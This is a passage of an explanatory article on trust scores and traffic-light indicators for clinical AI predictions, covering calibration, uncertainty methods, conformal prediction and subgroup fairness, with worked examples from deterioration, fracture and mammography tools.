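# Trust scores and traffic-light indicators for AI predictions in medicine

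## What does a green, amber or red light beside an AI prediction claim?

A trust score is a number attached to a single AI prediction that indicates how far a clinician can rely on it. A traffic-light indicator divides that score into green, amber and red bands. Designers have proposed such indicators for software that estimates a patient's risk or reads a scan. Clinicians often have little other information for judging these predictions. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) observes that few have seen the validation data of the tools they must act on. Some indicators reflect only the model's uncertainty, such as the light that *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* (van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) suggests for tumour imaging. Composite indicators combine uncertainty with a measure of how fairly the model treats the patient's group.

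Either kind of indicator is useful if clinicians who see it follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, which is called appropriate reliance. Clinicians may also come to trust the system more, but their trust can grow while their decisions stay the same or get worse.

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a medical ward with pneumonia. A model estimates her risk of deterioration in the next day at 12%, and an amber light appears beside the number. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the Epic Deterioration Index, a real model of this kind, predicts whether an inpatient will deteriorate, meaning that they will need a rapid response team or intensive care, have a cardiac arrest, or die.

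The 12% is the woman's estimated risk, and the amber light means that this estimate should be used with some caution. Risk and reliability vary independently, so the same 12% could come with a green light if the model had been trained on data from thousands of patients like her. A risk of 60% could also come with a green light, which would mean that the patient is probably in danger and that the estimate is sound.

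### Four things that carry the same colours

Hospital screens already use these colours to show the patient's own risk. In the CONCERN early warning system, a red, yellow, green or grey icon in the patient list shows nurses and doctors each patient's risk of deterioration, according to the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. A red icon is a reason to go to the patient's bedside.

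A colour could also grade a whole model. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, lists the evidence a hospital would need for such a grade: whether stated risks match actual outcomes, whether performance holds up in each group of patients, and whether the model's uncertainty rises when patients differ from those in the training data. The Epic Sepsis Model would have earned a poor grade at one large academic centre, where Abdelqader and colleagues report that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Its area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

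A grade of this kind is the same for every patient, which limits its use at the bedside. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* advises that a clinician can have high confidence in a technology but still need to place low confidence in its output for a particular patient. The chance of error in a laboratory test stays fairly constant across broad categories of patients or varies in known ways, but in an AI prediction it may depend on features of the data that nobody has identified.

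Finally, a colour can rate a type of use. In the traffic-light scheme of Abdelqader and colleagues, the green zone covers drafts of patient leaflets and chart summaries for a clinician to review, where ordinary professional checking is enough. The yellow zone covers risk alerts, diagnostic suggestions and the reordering of imaging worklists, which need local validation, mandatory human review, audit trails and monitoring by subgroup. The red zone covers autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, which should be avoided without formal evidence and governance. A deterioration alert is therefore yellow for every patient, whatever number it shows.

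So the woman with pneumonia could correctly get a green light for her risk, a red light for the reliability of the estimate and a yellow light for the kind of use at the same time.

The clash between risk and reliability is the dangerous one, because the two readings call for different actions. Suppose the screen shows 60% and a red light. A nurse who takes red to mean "high risk" calls the rapid response team. A nurse who takes it to mean "do not rely on this" sets the number aside and examines the patient. A green light beside the 60% is worse. It may mean that the estimate is reliable, but someone used to the CONCERN column could read it as "this patient is fine" and walk past a patient whose risk the model had estimated correctly. Adding a reliability light in the same three colours to a list that already has a risk column would invite this mistake.

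### What can be wrong with the 12%

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 12%, about 12 should deteriorate. If 30 do, the model is badly calibrated, however well it ranks patients by risk. In symbols, calibration requires that P(event | stated risk = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so one patient's deterioration does not by itself make a 12% prediction wrong.

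Even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 12% leaves the woman's own outcome uncertain. Some of this uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or chance in the case itself and more training data would not remove it. For example, only one of two patients with identical charts might inhale food during the night. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited or unrepresentative training data. If the woman has a transplanted kidney and the training data included very few transplant patients, the true figure for people like her might be 4% or 35%, and more data could resolve that uncertainty.

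A stated probability already expresses the first kind of uncertainty. Twelve per cent means the event could happen but probably won't. An amber light is therefore most useful when it reflects something the probability leaves out, such as the missing transplant patients.

A subgroup gap is a difference in some measure of a model's performance between groups of patients. A model that misses 10% of deteriorations in men and 20% in women has a gap of ten percentage points. The gap is a reason to be careful with women's results in general, but it does not show whether the model is wrong about a particular woman.

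### Risk or reliability in products now in use

Several commercial products already have three-level outputs, and most of them show risk. The fracture detectors are the hardest to classify, because their middle level is called "doubt". *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* (Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 3,414 radiographs of injured children at the University Children's Hospital Zurich. BoneView gives "doubt" when its fracture score is between 50% and 90%. Milvue Suite does so from 0.10 up to 0.90, so scores of 0.15 and 0.85 get the same word. For its middle level, RBfracture draws a dashed box instead of a solid one.

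In each case the underlying scale measures suspicion of a fracture, and "doubt" is the middle of it. A middling score carries some information about reliability, because on a yes-or-no question it means that either answer has a fair chance of being wrong. *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software* describes BoneView's "doubt" label as marking uncertain findings that need additional review. But the middle band doesn't flag wrong predictions that score high. Machine learning models can give wrong answers with high confidence scores, as Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, and an unusual image that happens to score 95% would appear as a plain positive.

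The meaning of "doubt" also depends on the product and the body part. The table shows the share of doubt marks in the Zurich data that were real fractures.

| Detector | Lower leg | Forearm | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | 61% (40 of 66) | 44% (47 of 106) | 28% (44 of 157) |
| Milvue Suite | 29% (2 of 7) | 58% (18 of 31) | 19% (12 of 64) |
| RBfracture | 71% (55 of 78) | 76% (84 of 111) | 54% (96 of 179) |

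If BoneView's score were a calibrated probability, then in every body part, between 50% and 90% of its "doubt" marks would be fractures. This is true for the lower leg but not the elbow. A doctor who learned from lower-leg images how often a doubt mark is a fracture would overestimate the rate for elbows by a factor of two.

Score bands in mammography tools more plainly show risk. A Norwegian research model outlines regions of the breast in green, yellow, orange or red as the risk of cancer rises, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*. Transpara, a commercial tool, gives each examination a score from 1 to 98 and calls it low, intermediate or elevated. None of these bands indicates how dependable the score is for a particular woman. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck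 and colleagues (2026) followed 24,427 screening examinations at one American institution and found that the cancer rate among "elevated" examinations varied with the woman's history. It was 13.6% in women with no earlier breast procedure, 5.5% after breast surgery, and 4.9% in women with a metal or gel marker left from a biopsy.

Counting intermediate and elevated scores together, the tool found about nine in ten cancers in all three groups, so the difference between the groups is in false alarms. The smaller groups together had only 17 cancers with an elevated score, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A radiologist who sees "elevated" cannot tell from the band that this difference exists.

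Vara, a tool used in German breast screening, comes closest to a reliability signal. It labels some examinations negative and a few positive, and leaves the rest "unclassified". *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* explains that the "AI is not confident enough" to make a statement about these. This is close to abstention, in which a system withholds its prediction and leaves the case to a human. But Vara derives all three labels from scores of suspicion, so it too cannot flag errors made with high confidence.

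### Why clinicians ask for such signals

A radiologist in the interview study *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Radiologists who worked with van Daalen and colleagues on a model for rare chest tumours wanted to know how sure they could be of its prediction for a new patient, given that nobody could enlarge the dataset.

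The fullest account comes from Kelly and colleagues, who interviewed five psychologists at an online psychiatric clinic in Denmark. The psychologists screened invented patients using a model that gives a probability for each of four treatments. The screen showed each probability as a violin plot, a rounded shape whose position shows the probability and whose spread shows how much it varies between repeated runs of the model. The psychologists kept mixing up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. One would accept a probability of 70% if the spread was small, and would send a case to the whole team if the shapes overlapped too much.

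The study reports a view that the plots would not be enough for deployment, and that the software would also need to notify users when to trust it and when not to, based on its own uncertainty. The motive is clear from the rest of the interviews. Screening has to be fast, and the psychologists hoped to pass clear cases straight to interview and spend their time on the unclear ones. The evidence is thin, though, because the study gives the finding in a single sentence, without a quotation or a count of who held the view, and nobody tested whether such notices would improve a decision.

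The interviews also show why trust is a poor measure of success. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always determine whether someone relies on the model. A doctor may trust the deterioration model and still go to see the woman with pneumonia, while a colleague who distrusts it may follow it at four in the morning because there is no one else to ask. One of the Danish psychologists trusted the model more after using it because it agreed with them, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Nobody had given the participants any data on how often the model was right.

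Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed 56 staff at two Danish emergency departments that had RBfracture. Thirty-eight trusted the algorithm to detect fractures correctly, but only 17 used it daily, although 38 assessed radiographs every day. The most common reason for not using it was that the result came too late; lack of trust was a less common reason. Fifty-four staff felt more confident when the software drew a red box around a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident ruling one out when it drew nothing. Jul and colleagues found this surprising because developers typically tune such software to avoid missing fractures, even if that means more false alarms, which should make an image without a box the more reliable result.

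### False green and false red

One of the two ways a reliability light can fail is a false green, which marks a wrong prediction as dependable. This tends to lead to over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. For example, a nurse might think the woman with pneumonia looks worse than she did at noon, but see a prediction of 12% with a green light and decide not to call the doctor.

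A German screening study counted something close to false greens. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 260,739 women whose radiologists used Vara. The software tagged 154,891 of the examinations as normal, and 20 of those women proved to have cancer. That rate is very low, but it includes only the cancers that radiologists caught despite the tag, not any that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. Normal images are quicker to read anyway, so the difference does not prove that the tag made anyone careless, but any drop in care it did cause would affect the images tagged normal.

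A false red marks a correct prediction as unreliable and leads to under-reliance, where doctors reject correct advice. Altmann-Schneider and colleagues estimated the possible loss by recalculating their results with every "doubt" mark counted as no fracture. On elbows, RBfracture's sensitivity, the share of real fractures it finds, fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. Its specificity, the share of uninjured bones it correctly leaves unmarked, rose from 86.8% to 98.7%. A doctor who ignored every "doubt" mark would avoid many false alarms but miss about another one in seven elbow fractures.

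Repeated false reds also cause alert fatigue, in which staff respond less to warnings after many have proved unhelpful. For example, when the third sepsis alert of the shift comes for a patient who is clinically well, the nurse dismisses it without getting up. Risk alerts already cause plenty of fatigue. At Stanford, the Epic Deterioration Index alerted staff at a score of 65. In the validation study, about one in five alerts at that cutoff came before a real deterioration. A warning about reliability would compete with these alerts for staff attention. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a clinician in a heart and lung surgery intensive care unit said that if critical red alerts came once a week and turned out to be reliable, every one would send the clinician straight to a computer.

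## How is the uncertainty of one prediction turned into a score?

How often a traffic light shows green for a wrong prediction depends on how the uncertainty score is computed. Designers can compute it from the model's probability for its prediction, from disagreement between versions of the model, or from how much the patient differs from those in the training data. They can also use conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that includes the correct one at a stated rate. These methods respond to different kinds of uncertainty, and each misses some errors.

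### The model's own probability

The cheapest score needs nothing beyond the prediction itself. It treats a probability near 0% or 100% as certain and one near 50% as uncertain. The usual formula is the entropy of the probability *p*:

u = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

This gives a score of 1 at 50% and 0 at both 0% and 100%. The woman with pneumonia, at 12%, gets 0.53, and a patient at 1% gets 0.08.

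The score depends on the accuracy of the probability, so developers often recalibrate the model first. They run it on patients whose data were not used to build it, compare the predicted risks with actual outcomes, and fit a curve that converts predicted risks into observed rates. If 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12% deteriorated, the screen would show 20% for later patients with that prediction. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows such a curve for a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, the true rate was probably between 25% and 45%.

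Recalibration corrects everyone with the same stated risk by the same amount. Suppose two women have a stated risk of 12%, and one has a kind of transplanted kidney that was rare in the model's training data. Recalibration moves both to 20%, and they get the same entropy. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) point out in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that recalibration also usually leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. A patient whom the model wrongly ranked among the safest therefore usually stays there. So the entropy score reflects aleatoric uncertainty, as far as the model has estimated it, and misses epistemic uncertainty. A light based on entropy would just restate the risk, because every patient with a stated risk of 12% would get the same colour.

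Language models can also state their confidence as a number, and here too a score can be well calibrated but useless. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested two small open models on multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the hardest set of questions, one of them, MedGemma, answered 24% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points. Retraining lowered its confidence and cut that gap to 18 points, but the scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the right one had the higher confidence only about 51% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. On the easier questions used for retraining, the same figure rose from 63% to 93%, so the method can work where the model has learned enough about the subject.

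### Disagreement between versions of the model

A second approach is to build the model many times and measure how much one patient's result changes. With neural networks, developers may train several copies from different random starting points, called an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation because it uses one network and switches off a random part of it on each run. The violin plots that the Danish psychologists read showed this kind of spread between runs.

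For ordinary risk models, statisticians often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the development data, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They rebuild the model from scratch on that sample, including the choice of predictors, and recalculate the patient's risk. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an uncertainty interval for that patient.

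Riley and colleagues did this with two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed one on 40,830 patients and the other on a random 500 of them, then applied both to the same five people. The model developed on 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that a different sample of 500 patients could have put the same person at low or very high risk. In a simulation with samples of 50 patients, the estimates for one person could range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

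The score can be the width of the interval, or the share of model versions whose predictions fall on the same side of a treatment threshold. Suppose doctors treat at a risk of 5%, and 60% of the versions put the patient below that and 40% put them above it. The decision then remains uncertain, and Riley and colleagues suggest that more information may be needed.

Averaging the predictions of all the bootstrap versions can change the main estimate. In one example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the bootstrap average is 4.7%, so he would not choose a biopsy.

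Disagreement between the versions captures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from having too few patients, or too few of a certain kind. It misses errors that all the versions share. If the deterioration model has no input for transplanted kidneys, every version treats the woman as an ordinary pneumonia patient, and they may all give nearly the same wrong figure. Riley and colleagues also warn that if the development method produces badly calibrated risks, the intervals describe the spread of those badly calibrated risks.

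Most published models come as a single equation or web tool that gives one number. To show an interval for a new patient, a hospital would need more from the developers, such as all thousand bootstrap versions of the model.

### Distance from the training patients

Distance scores address the transplant problem more directly by measuring how similar the new patient is to patients in the training data. Each feature, such as age or heart rate, is an axis, and each patient is a point. If the new patient's point lies among those of training patients who had the predicted outcome, the training data support the prediction.

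The score of Jiang and colleagues compares two distances. The first step is to clean up each class of training cases by removing a chosen fraction that lie in the emptiest regions, since these may be outliers. The second is to measure how far the new case is from what remains of each class:

Jiang ratio = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

A ratio above 1 means the case lies closer to the class the model chose than to any other, while a ratio below 1 is a warning that another class is closer.

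Van Daalen and colleagues use a different formula, in which lower values are better:

U = D × (D / a)

Here D is the distance to the nearest training case of the predicted class, and a is the distance to the nearest case of another class. Apart from the cleaning step, D/a is the reciprocal of the Jiang ratio. Multiplying it by D makes the score also depend on the absolute distance. An example with two invented patients shows the difference.

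| | D, to the predicted class | a, to the other class | Jiang ratio | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Patient B | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Patient B is ten times as far from everyone in the training data. U is also ten times as high for patient B, but the Jiang ratio is the same for both patients. U is more useful here to a clinician who wants to know whether the training data include anyone like this patient.

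Both scores depend on how the designer measures distance. If age is in years and temperature in degrees, a ten-year age gap outweighs a fever, so the features need a common scale. The number of features matters even more. Jiang and colleagues tested their ratio on five standard datasets of modest size with three types of model, and it identified right and wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did. On image datasets, with hundreds or thousands of pixel values per case, it offered little or no improvement, even when they measured distance inside the neural network instead of between raw pixels. A distance score is therefore more promising for a model that uses a few vital signs than for one that uses whole scans.

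### Three tumours and one amber light

Van Daalen and colleagues tried U on a model that uses CT scans to sort tumours of the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, into low and high risk. They trained it on 100 patients and tested it on 32, of whom it classified 75% correctly. The model has only two inputs, the roundness of the tumour and a measure of its brightness, so each patient can be plotted as a point on a two-dimensional graph. A predicted probability of 36% or more counts as high risk, because 36% of the training patients had high-risk tumours.

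They calculated U for both classes and chose the class with the lower value as the final answer. With two classes, this always picks the class of the single nearest training patient, so the uncertainty score changes the model's prediction whenever that patient belongs to the other class. Their three worked examples show the consequences.

| Tumour | Stated probability of high risk | Distance to nearest low-risk case | Distance to nearest high-risk case | Final class (its U) | Pathology |
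|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.19 | 0.28 | Low (0.13) | Low |
| 2 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.34 | Low (0.11) | High |
| 3 | 98% | 3.83 | 0.51 | High (0.07) | Low |

Using the score corrected the model's mistake on tumour 1 but overturned a correct prediction on tumour 2. The answer for tumour 3 was wrong, even though it had the best score of the three and a stated probability of 98%.

In the third case, the distance of 0.51 is fairly large for this dataset, where three-quarters of the distances within the high-risk group were 0.38 or less. But the nearest low-risk case was much farther away, so D/a was only 0.13, and multiplying by it kept U low despite the patient's isolation. U therefore detects the isolation of a patient like B, who is far from both classes and only twice as far from one as from the other, but it can miss that of a patient who is far from one class and many times farther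 from the other. These three cases are illustrations and cannot show how often each kind of mistake happens.

There is even less evidence for the traffic light of van Daalen and colleagues. They tried it on one patient, a 67-year-old man with prostate cancer whose scan happened to show a lump near the thymus. The model gave a 10% probability of high risk. To set the light, they compared his distance to the nearest low-risk case with the distances in the training data. Amber covered the range from the median to the 75th percentile. His distance was 0.21, just above the median of 0.20, so the light was amber. The doctors treated the prostate cancer and monitored the lump, so there was no pathology to check the prediction against.

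This light uses only D, which can contradict U. Under the same rule, tumour 3 would be red because its D of 0.51 is above the 75th percentile, although its U was the lowest of the three. Tumour 2 would be green even though its final class was wrong.

### A second opinion from summary statistics

Distance scores need the training data, or at least a stored copy of its features, and hospitals often cannot share these. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) presents an unreliability score that needs only summary statistics such as averages. The paper tests it on GRACE, a widely used estimate of the risk of dying within six months of a heart attack or unstable angina.

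Their method builds a rough second model. It describes the patients who died and the patients who survived by two bell-shaped distributions, each covering all the features together. From each distribution a computer draws at least a million artificial patients and calculates their GRACE risks. Comparing the two sets, and allowing for how common death is, gives the probability that someone with a given GRACE risk belongs to the group who died. The unreliability score is the gap between the two estimates:

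unreliability = | second model's probability of death, given the GRACE risk − GRACE risk |

The score is the difference between the risk predicted by GRACE and the risk predicted by a second model. If GRACE gives 40% and the second model gives 25%, the score is 0.15. Myers and colleagues advise caution with predictions that score above 0.11, which are the 1% with the highest scores.

In that 1%, GRACE underestimated the risk of death, had larger errors than in other patients, and was much worse at identifying who would die. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, a post about the study, describes its performance in this group as "close to random guessing". The finding is useful, but it concerns only about 290 test patients. A low score also doesn't guarantee a good estimate, because it means only that the two models give similar estimates. Both can be poor if the recorded features do not separate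 those who die from those who survive.

Myers and colleagues tested the Jiang ratio on the same data, and it did poorly. GRACE was about as accurate in the 1% of patients with the lowest ratios as in everyone else. On a second model, for stroke in hospital, the least trusted predictions were more accurate than the rest. Only about 0.5% of the patients in that dataset had a stroke, which left few stroke cases to measure a distance to. Myers and colleagues had invented a rival score, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, theirs is the more relevant test for a deterioration model, because serious events on a ward are also rare.

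The unreliability score is limited because its formula uses no information about the patient except the GRACE risk. Two patients with the same risk therefore get the same score, however unusual one of them is. In practice, the score shows which parts of the GRACE scale to distrust, and these tend to be the high risks when outcomes are rare.

### Training the model to be less sure of its mistakes

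*CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the models are trained instead of adding a score afterwards. The models use hospital discharge summaries to predict events such as death within seven days of going home. A language model first turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar patients have similar lists. Thirty-two small classifiers then estimate the risk, and the system averages their estimates.

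CURA adds two penalties to the usual training. The first punishes confident mistakes. Let *a* be the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and *u* the entropy of its prediction:

penalty = −(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u)

For a patient with a stated 2% risk of death, the penalty is about 0.19 if the patient lives and 1.92 if the patient dies, so this confident prediction is penalised ten times as much if it is wrong. The second penalty pulls each prediction towards the death rate among the 200 most similar training patients, most strongly when those patients' outcomes are mixed.

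CURA ranked patients by their risk of dying within seven days better than the ordinary model did, raising the area under the curve from 0.852 to 0.892. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.032 to 0.015 (lower is better). But only 0.88% of these patients died, and giving each of them a risk of 0.88% would produce a Brier score of about 0.009. CURA's probabilities were therefore much better calibrated than the ordinary model's, but still far from well calibrated. This is probably because all these models give extra weight to the rare deaths during training, which pushes predicted risks upwards.

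Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the model had placed in a "safe region", where risk and entropy are both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of five tasks. Entropy is calculated from the risk, so it adds no new information, and the two conditions together just mean a risk below about 1.3%. Raising every patient's predicted risk could also lower the false reassurance rate.

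The comparison with other methods has a similar weakness, because Wang and colleagues also scored ensembles and dropout by the entropy of their average prediction. That score discards the disagreement between model versions that sets those methods apart. The study shows that CURA produces better probabilities on old records from one hospital, but it does not show whether CURA's entropy would be a better warning light than a measure of disagreement.

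### Conformal prediction

Riley and colleagues mention conformal prediction as an emerging approach. It can be added to any model that assigns a probability to each answer, and it replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers.

Developers set aside, say, 99 patients whose outcomes they know and whom the model has not seen. For each one, they calculate a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. They then choose a success rate, such as 90%, which makes the 90th smallest value the limit. If that limit is 0.70, the set for a new patient includes every answer with a strangeness value of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

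The woman with pneumonia has a 12% probability of deteriorating and an 88% probability of staying stable, so her set contains only "stable". A patient with a 45% probability of deteriorating gets a set with both "stable" and "deteriorates", so the system doesn't predict a single outcome. A designer could show a set with one outcome as green and a set with both as red.

The method is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the model is poor. As long as new patients resemble the ones set aside, the prediction set will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. A poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

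The 90% target is an average, so the error rate can be higher for some patients. Suppose the system gives both possible answers for 50 of 100 patients, which can't be wrong. All ten permitted errors can then fall on the other 50, so one in five green lights would be false. The problem is worse when the event is rare. If 7% of patients deteriorate, a system that answers "stable" for everyone is right 93% of the time and meets the target while missing every deterioration. Developers can prevent this by setting separate limits for patients who deteriorated and patients who stayed stable. The success rate can also differ between groups of patients, which is a question of fairness.

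Conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It uses the model's probabilities to build each patient's prediction set, so the woman with the transplanted kidney gets the same set as any other patient with a predicted probability of 12%. Its coverage guarantee no longer holds if the mix of patients changes, for instance when the hospital opens a transplant unit.

### Confident errors that stay green

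With any of these scores, some predictions rated trustworthy will turn out wrong by chance. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 2% risk of deterioration. All of them resemble many training patients, and all versions of the model agree. Each estimate deserves its green light, but about 20 of the patients will still deteriorate, and no score calculated from the same inputs can identify them in advance. The guarantee that Jiang and colleagues prove for their ratio has the same limit. Under certain assumptions, a high ratio means that the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those inputs, which also makes mistakes.

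Other confident errors come from the training data and affect whole groups of patients. For example, a hospital might send everyone with pneumonia and asthma to a ward with extra nurses, where few of them deteriorate. A model trained there learns to predict a lower risk for pneumonia patients who also have asthma. It has seen plenty of such patients, so versions of the model trained on resampled data agree. The nearest training patients all did well, and so did the patients set aside for conformal prediction. At a second hospital without the extra nurses, the model gives a breathless man with asthma a risk of 2% and a green light. The score doesn't take into account that he is struggling to finish a sentence, which his nurse can see.

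## Can fairness be stated for a single patient?

The man with asthma gets a false green because the model underestimates risk for a whole group of patients. Fairness metrics are used to find errors like this in groups that share an age, sex, ethnicity or income, so some designers want to include one in the light. But the light applies to one patient, and nearly all of these metrics compare groups. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies, 61 that compare groups and two that concern individuals.

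Individual fairness means that similar patients get similar predictions. This requires deciding which patients are similar, and doctors could disagree about whether a 40-year-old and a 71-year-old with the same vital signs count as similar. According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), the lack of an agreed measure of similarity has held the idea back even in personalised medicine. A designer who wants a traffic light for fairness today therefore has to start from measures of group fairness.

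### Missed cases, calibration and coverage

Three group measures matter most for a deterioration model. Equal missed-case rates mean that the model fails to flag the same share of deteriorating patients in every group. Equal calibration means that, in every group, the event occurs in a share *p* of the patients given a stated risk of *p*, or P(event | stated risk = *p*, group) = *p*. Equal coverage means that conformal prediction sets contain the true outcome at the target rate in every group.

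If a condition is more common in one group than another, a model generally can't have both equal calibration and equal missed-case rates across the two groups. In an invented example, a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 40% and alerts staff at 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a stated risk of 40% | 500 | 100 |
| Patients with a stated risk of 10% | 500 | 900 |
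| Deteriorate after an alert | 200 | 40 |
| Deteriorate without an alert | 50 | 90 |
| Share of all patients who deteriorate | 25% | 13% |
| Share of deteriorations missed | 20% | 69% |

The stated risks are exactly right in both groups, but the model misses far more of the deteriorations in group B, because most deteriorations in that group occur among the many patients with a stated risk of 10%. Raising the stated risks in group B would make them miscalibrated. Lowering the alert cutoff for group B would catch more cases but cause more false alarms.

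Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind, using average scores instead of a cutoff. Their two conditions are that patients who deteriorate have the same average stated risk in both groups, and that patients who stay stable do too. A model that is calibrated in each group can meet both conditions only if the groups have equal rates of deterioration or the model predicts perfectly. In the example, the average stated risk of patients who deteriorate is 34% in group A and 19% in group B. The theorem still allows a calibrated model to have equal missed-case rates alone, for instance if the hospital sets a separate cutoff for each group.

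A designer must therefore choose a measure, and the choice depends on how staff use the prediction. For sepsis alerts, *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) favours the missed-case rate at a fixed rate of alarms, because more patients die with each hour that treatment is delayed. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks calibration, because people base decisions on the stated risk itself. A doctor who reads "12%" and decides whether to move the woman with pneumonia needs calibration, while a nurse who goes to the bedside only after an alert depends more on the missed-case rate.

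Neither measure shows whether using the model does patients any good. Only 19 of the 63 metrics in the review were made for health care, and only one of those, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness. It gives credit for cases found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the risk where doctors would act, so if they act at 20%, *w* is 0.25. Suppose 10% of patients deteriorate and the model's specificity is 85%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the net benefit is 0.046, equivalent to finding 4.6 cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. In a group where sensitivity is only 60%, it is 0.026. Matos and colleagues recommend this metric where there is a clear clinical reason for it, but say that it needs more testing. Net benefit also tends to be lower where the condition is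 rarer, so a gap between groups doesn't always mean that the model is worse for one of them.

### How 90% coverage can hide 72%

Suppose a conformal method with a 90% coverage target covers 92% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of a hospital's patients, and 72% of the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, so the method meets its target. Yet the true outcome lies outside the prediction set for 28% of the smaller group and only 8% of the larger one.

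The usual remedy is to calculate a separate limit for each group from that group's own patients, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes. The group with poor coverage can be the majority. On health survey data, *With Malice Towards None* (2019) found that one ordinary conformal method covered too few white participants and too many non-white ones.

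*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on American hospital records, with groups defined by race, sex and insurance. The last column shows how far each group's coverage was from the 90% target, averaged over the groups.

| Method | Overall coverage | Average answers per set | Average gap, in percentage points |
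|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for everyone | 90.8% | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Limits for one attribute at a time | 94.5% | 1.26 | 8.0 |
| Limits for every combination | 96.5% | 2.80 | 19.7 |
| Groups that the software learns | 90.2% | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| The new method of Zhong and colleagues | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.8 |

Setting separate limits for every combination of race, sex and insurance worked badly. It kept an average of 2.8 of the three possible answers, so it ruled out almost nothing. The gap also stayed wide, probably because some combinations had too few patients to set a stable limit. Software that learned its own groups did much better. The ordinary method's 27-point gap is uncertain because its overall coverage varied a lot over the 20 runs.

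The system can also be less useful for one group even when coverage is equal. If the model predicts less well for that group, the method reaches 90% coverage by giving larger prediction sets, so those patients get more red lights and the system abstains for them more often.

Zhong and colleagues explain that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each possible patient and still give usefully small prediction sets. The nearest substitute is a guarantee for groups of patients whose predictions tend to go wrong in similar ways.

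### Signal 1: past performance in the patient's group

A fairness light could still show several things about a patient. To compare them, suppose the woman with pneumonia is Black and the model uses a reading from a pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. In a 2020 study that Roy and colleagues summarise, these devices failed to detect dangerously low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. If the woman's reading is too high, her stated risk of 12% may be too low.

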